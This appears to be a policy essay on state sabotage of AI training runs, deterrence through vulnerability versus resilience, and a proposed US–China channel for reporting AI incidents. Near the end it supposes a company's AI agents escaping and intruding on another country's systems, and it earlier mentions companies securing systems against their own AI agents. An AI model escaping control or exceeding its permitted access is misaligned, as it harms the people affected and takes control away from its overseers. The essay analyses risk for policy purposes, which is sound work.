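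Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They model this agreement on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses so that each remained vulnerable to the other. They also think fortification is impractical, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

That is a reason to expect data centers to remain vulnerable to missiles, but not to hackers. Even if no state threatens them, companies have reason to improve their cybersecurity to guard against thieves, other criminals and their own AI agents. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want model weights better protected, to keep them from terrorists. Securing a company's systems against well-funded criminals would almost inevitably make sabotage by a foreign government harder too.

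More recent RAND work favors making AI projects harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, hope to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

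Whether resilience or vulnerability is safer depends on what a government does when it can't sabotage its rival's AI project. It may turn to missiles if it expects to lose everything by coming second, or do nothing if it thinks it could survive that. Protecting AI projects will therefore reduce the danger more if governments can also reassure each other about what the winner would do.

### When a fault looks like sabotage

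Even if no government ever attacks, the threat of sabotage can make ordinary faults dangerous. Suppose one in five normal training runs disappoints its developers, and every sabotaged run does. If a rival sabotages 2% of runs, only about 9% of the disappointing runs were sabotaged, but that share rises to about 56% if the rival sabotages 20%.

When an AI training run disappoints and engineers find no evidence of the cause, their government has to rely on its estimate of how often the rival attacks to judge whether sabotage was to blame. A rival that announces it is ready to sabotage AI projects raises that estimate, even if it never attacks. Making the threat common knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, could therefore prevent governments from misreading real attacks but lead them to mistake ordinary failures for sabotage.

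Covert retaliation would make such a mistake hard to correct. A government that blamed a rival for an ordinary fault might secretly sabotage one of the rival's projects in return. If the rival discovered the tampering, it would think the attack was unprovoked. Each government would then believe that the other had started the conflict, and neither would have made the open accusation that might have exposed the mistake.

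The danger would be greater during another dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. If a major training run failed during such a crisis, officials would be less willing to wait several weeks for engineers to find the cause.

Better tools for diagnosing faults would reduce false alarms, but they would also make covert sabotage harder, which could push a determined attacker toward open force.

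### The US–China incident channel

Governments could also ask each other about a suspicious failure before responding to it. The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap.

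In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which also promise regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

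US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An accusation of sabotage would instead go from the victim to the suspected attacker, and neither government has published anything on whether the warning channel would handle one.

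In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that before such a channel could operate, each government would need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also quoted in the article, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government asking about a spoiled training run might not know which of these had happened.

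President Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but that no written statement included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December. As of early December, neither government appeared to have said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or whether the channel was in use.

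If the channel did accept accusations, a government could complain about an attack without rousing its own public, as Moscow did over the U-2 flights. But guilty and innocent governments alike would deny the accusation, and computer records might not prove who was responsible. The accusation would also tell a guilty government that its tampering had been found, so the company would want time to secure its systems and recover a clean checkpoint first.

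The channel is better suited to accidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. An early warning might help. If Beijing told Washington that a Chinese company's agents had escaped, and did so before any American had noticed the damage, the warning would be fairly convincing, because a saboteur trying to stay hidden would have little reason to send it.

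Washington or Beijing could also use the channel to deliver private threats of sabotage. But if Sullivan is right about how Beijing sees American proposals, American threats would confirm its suspicions, and it might stop using the channel to report accidents.
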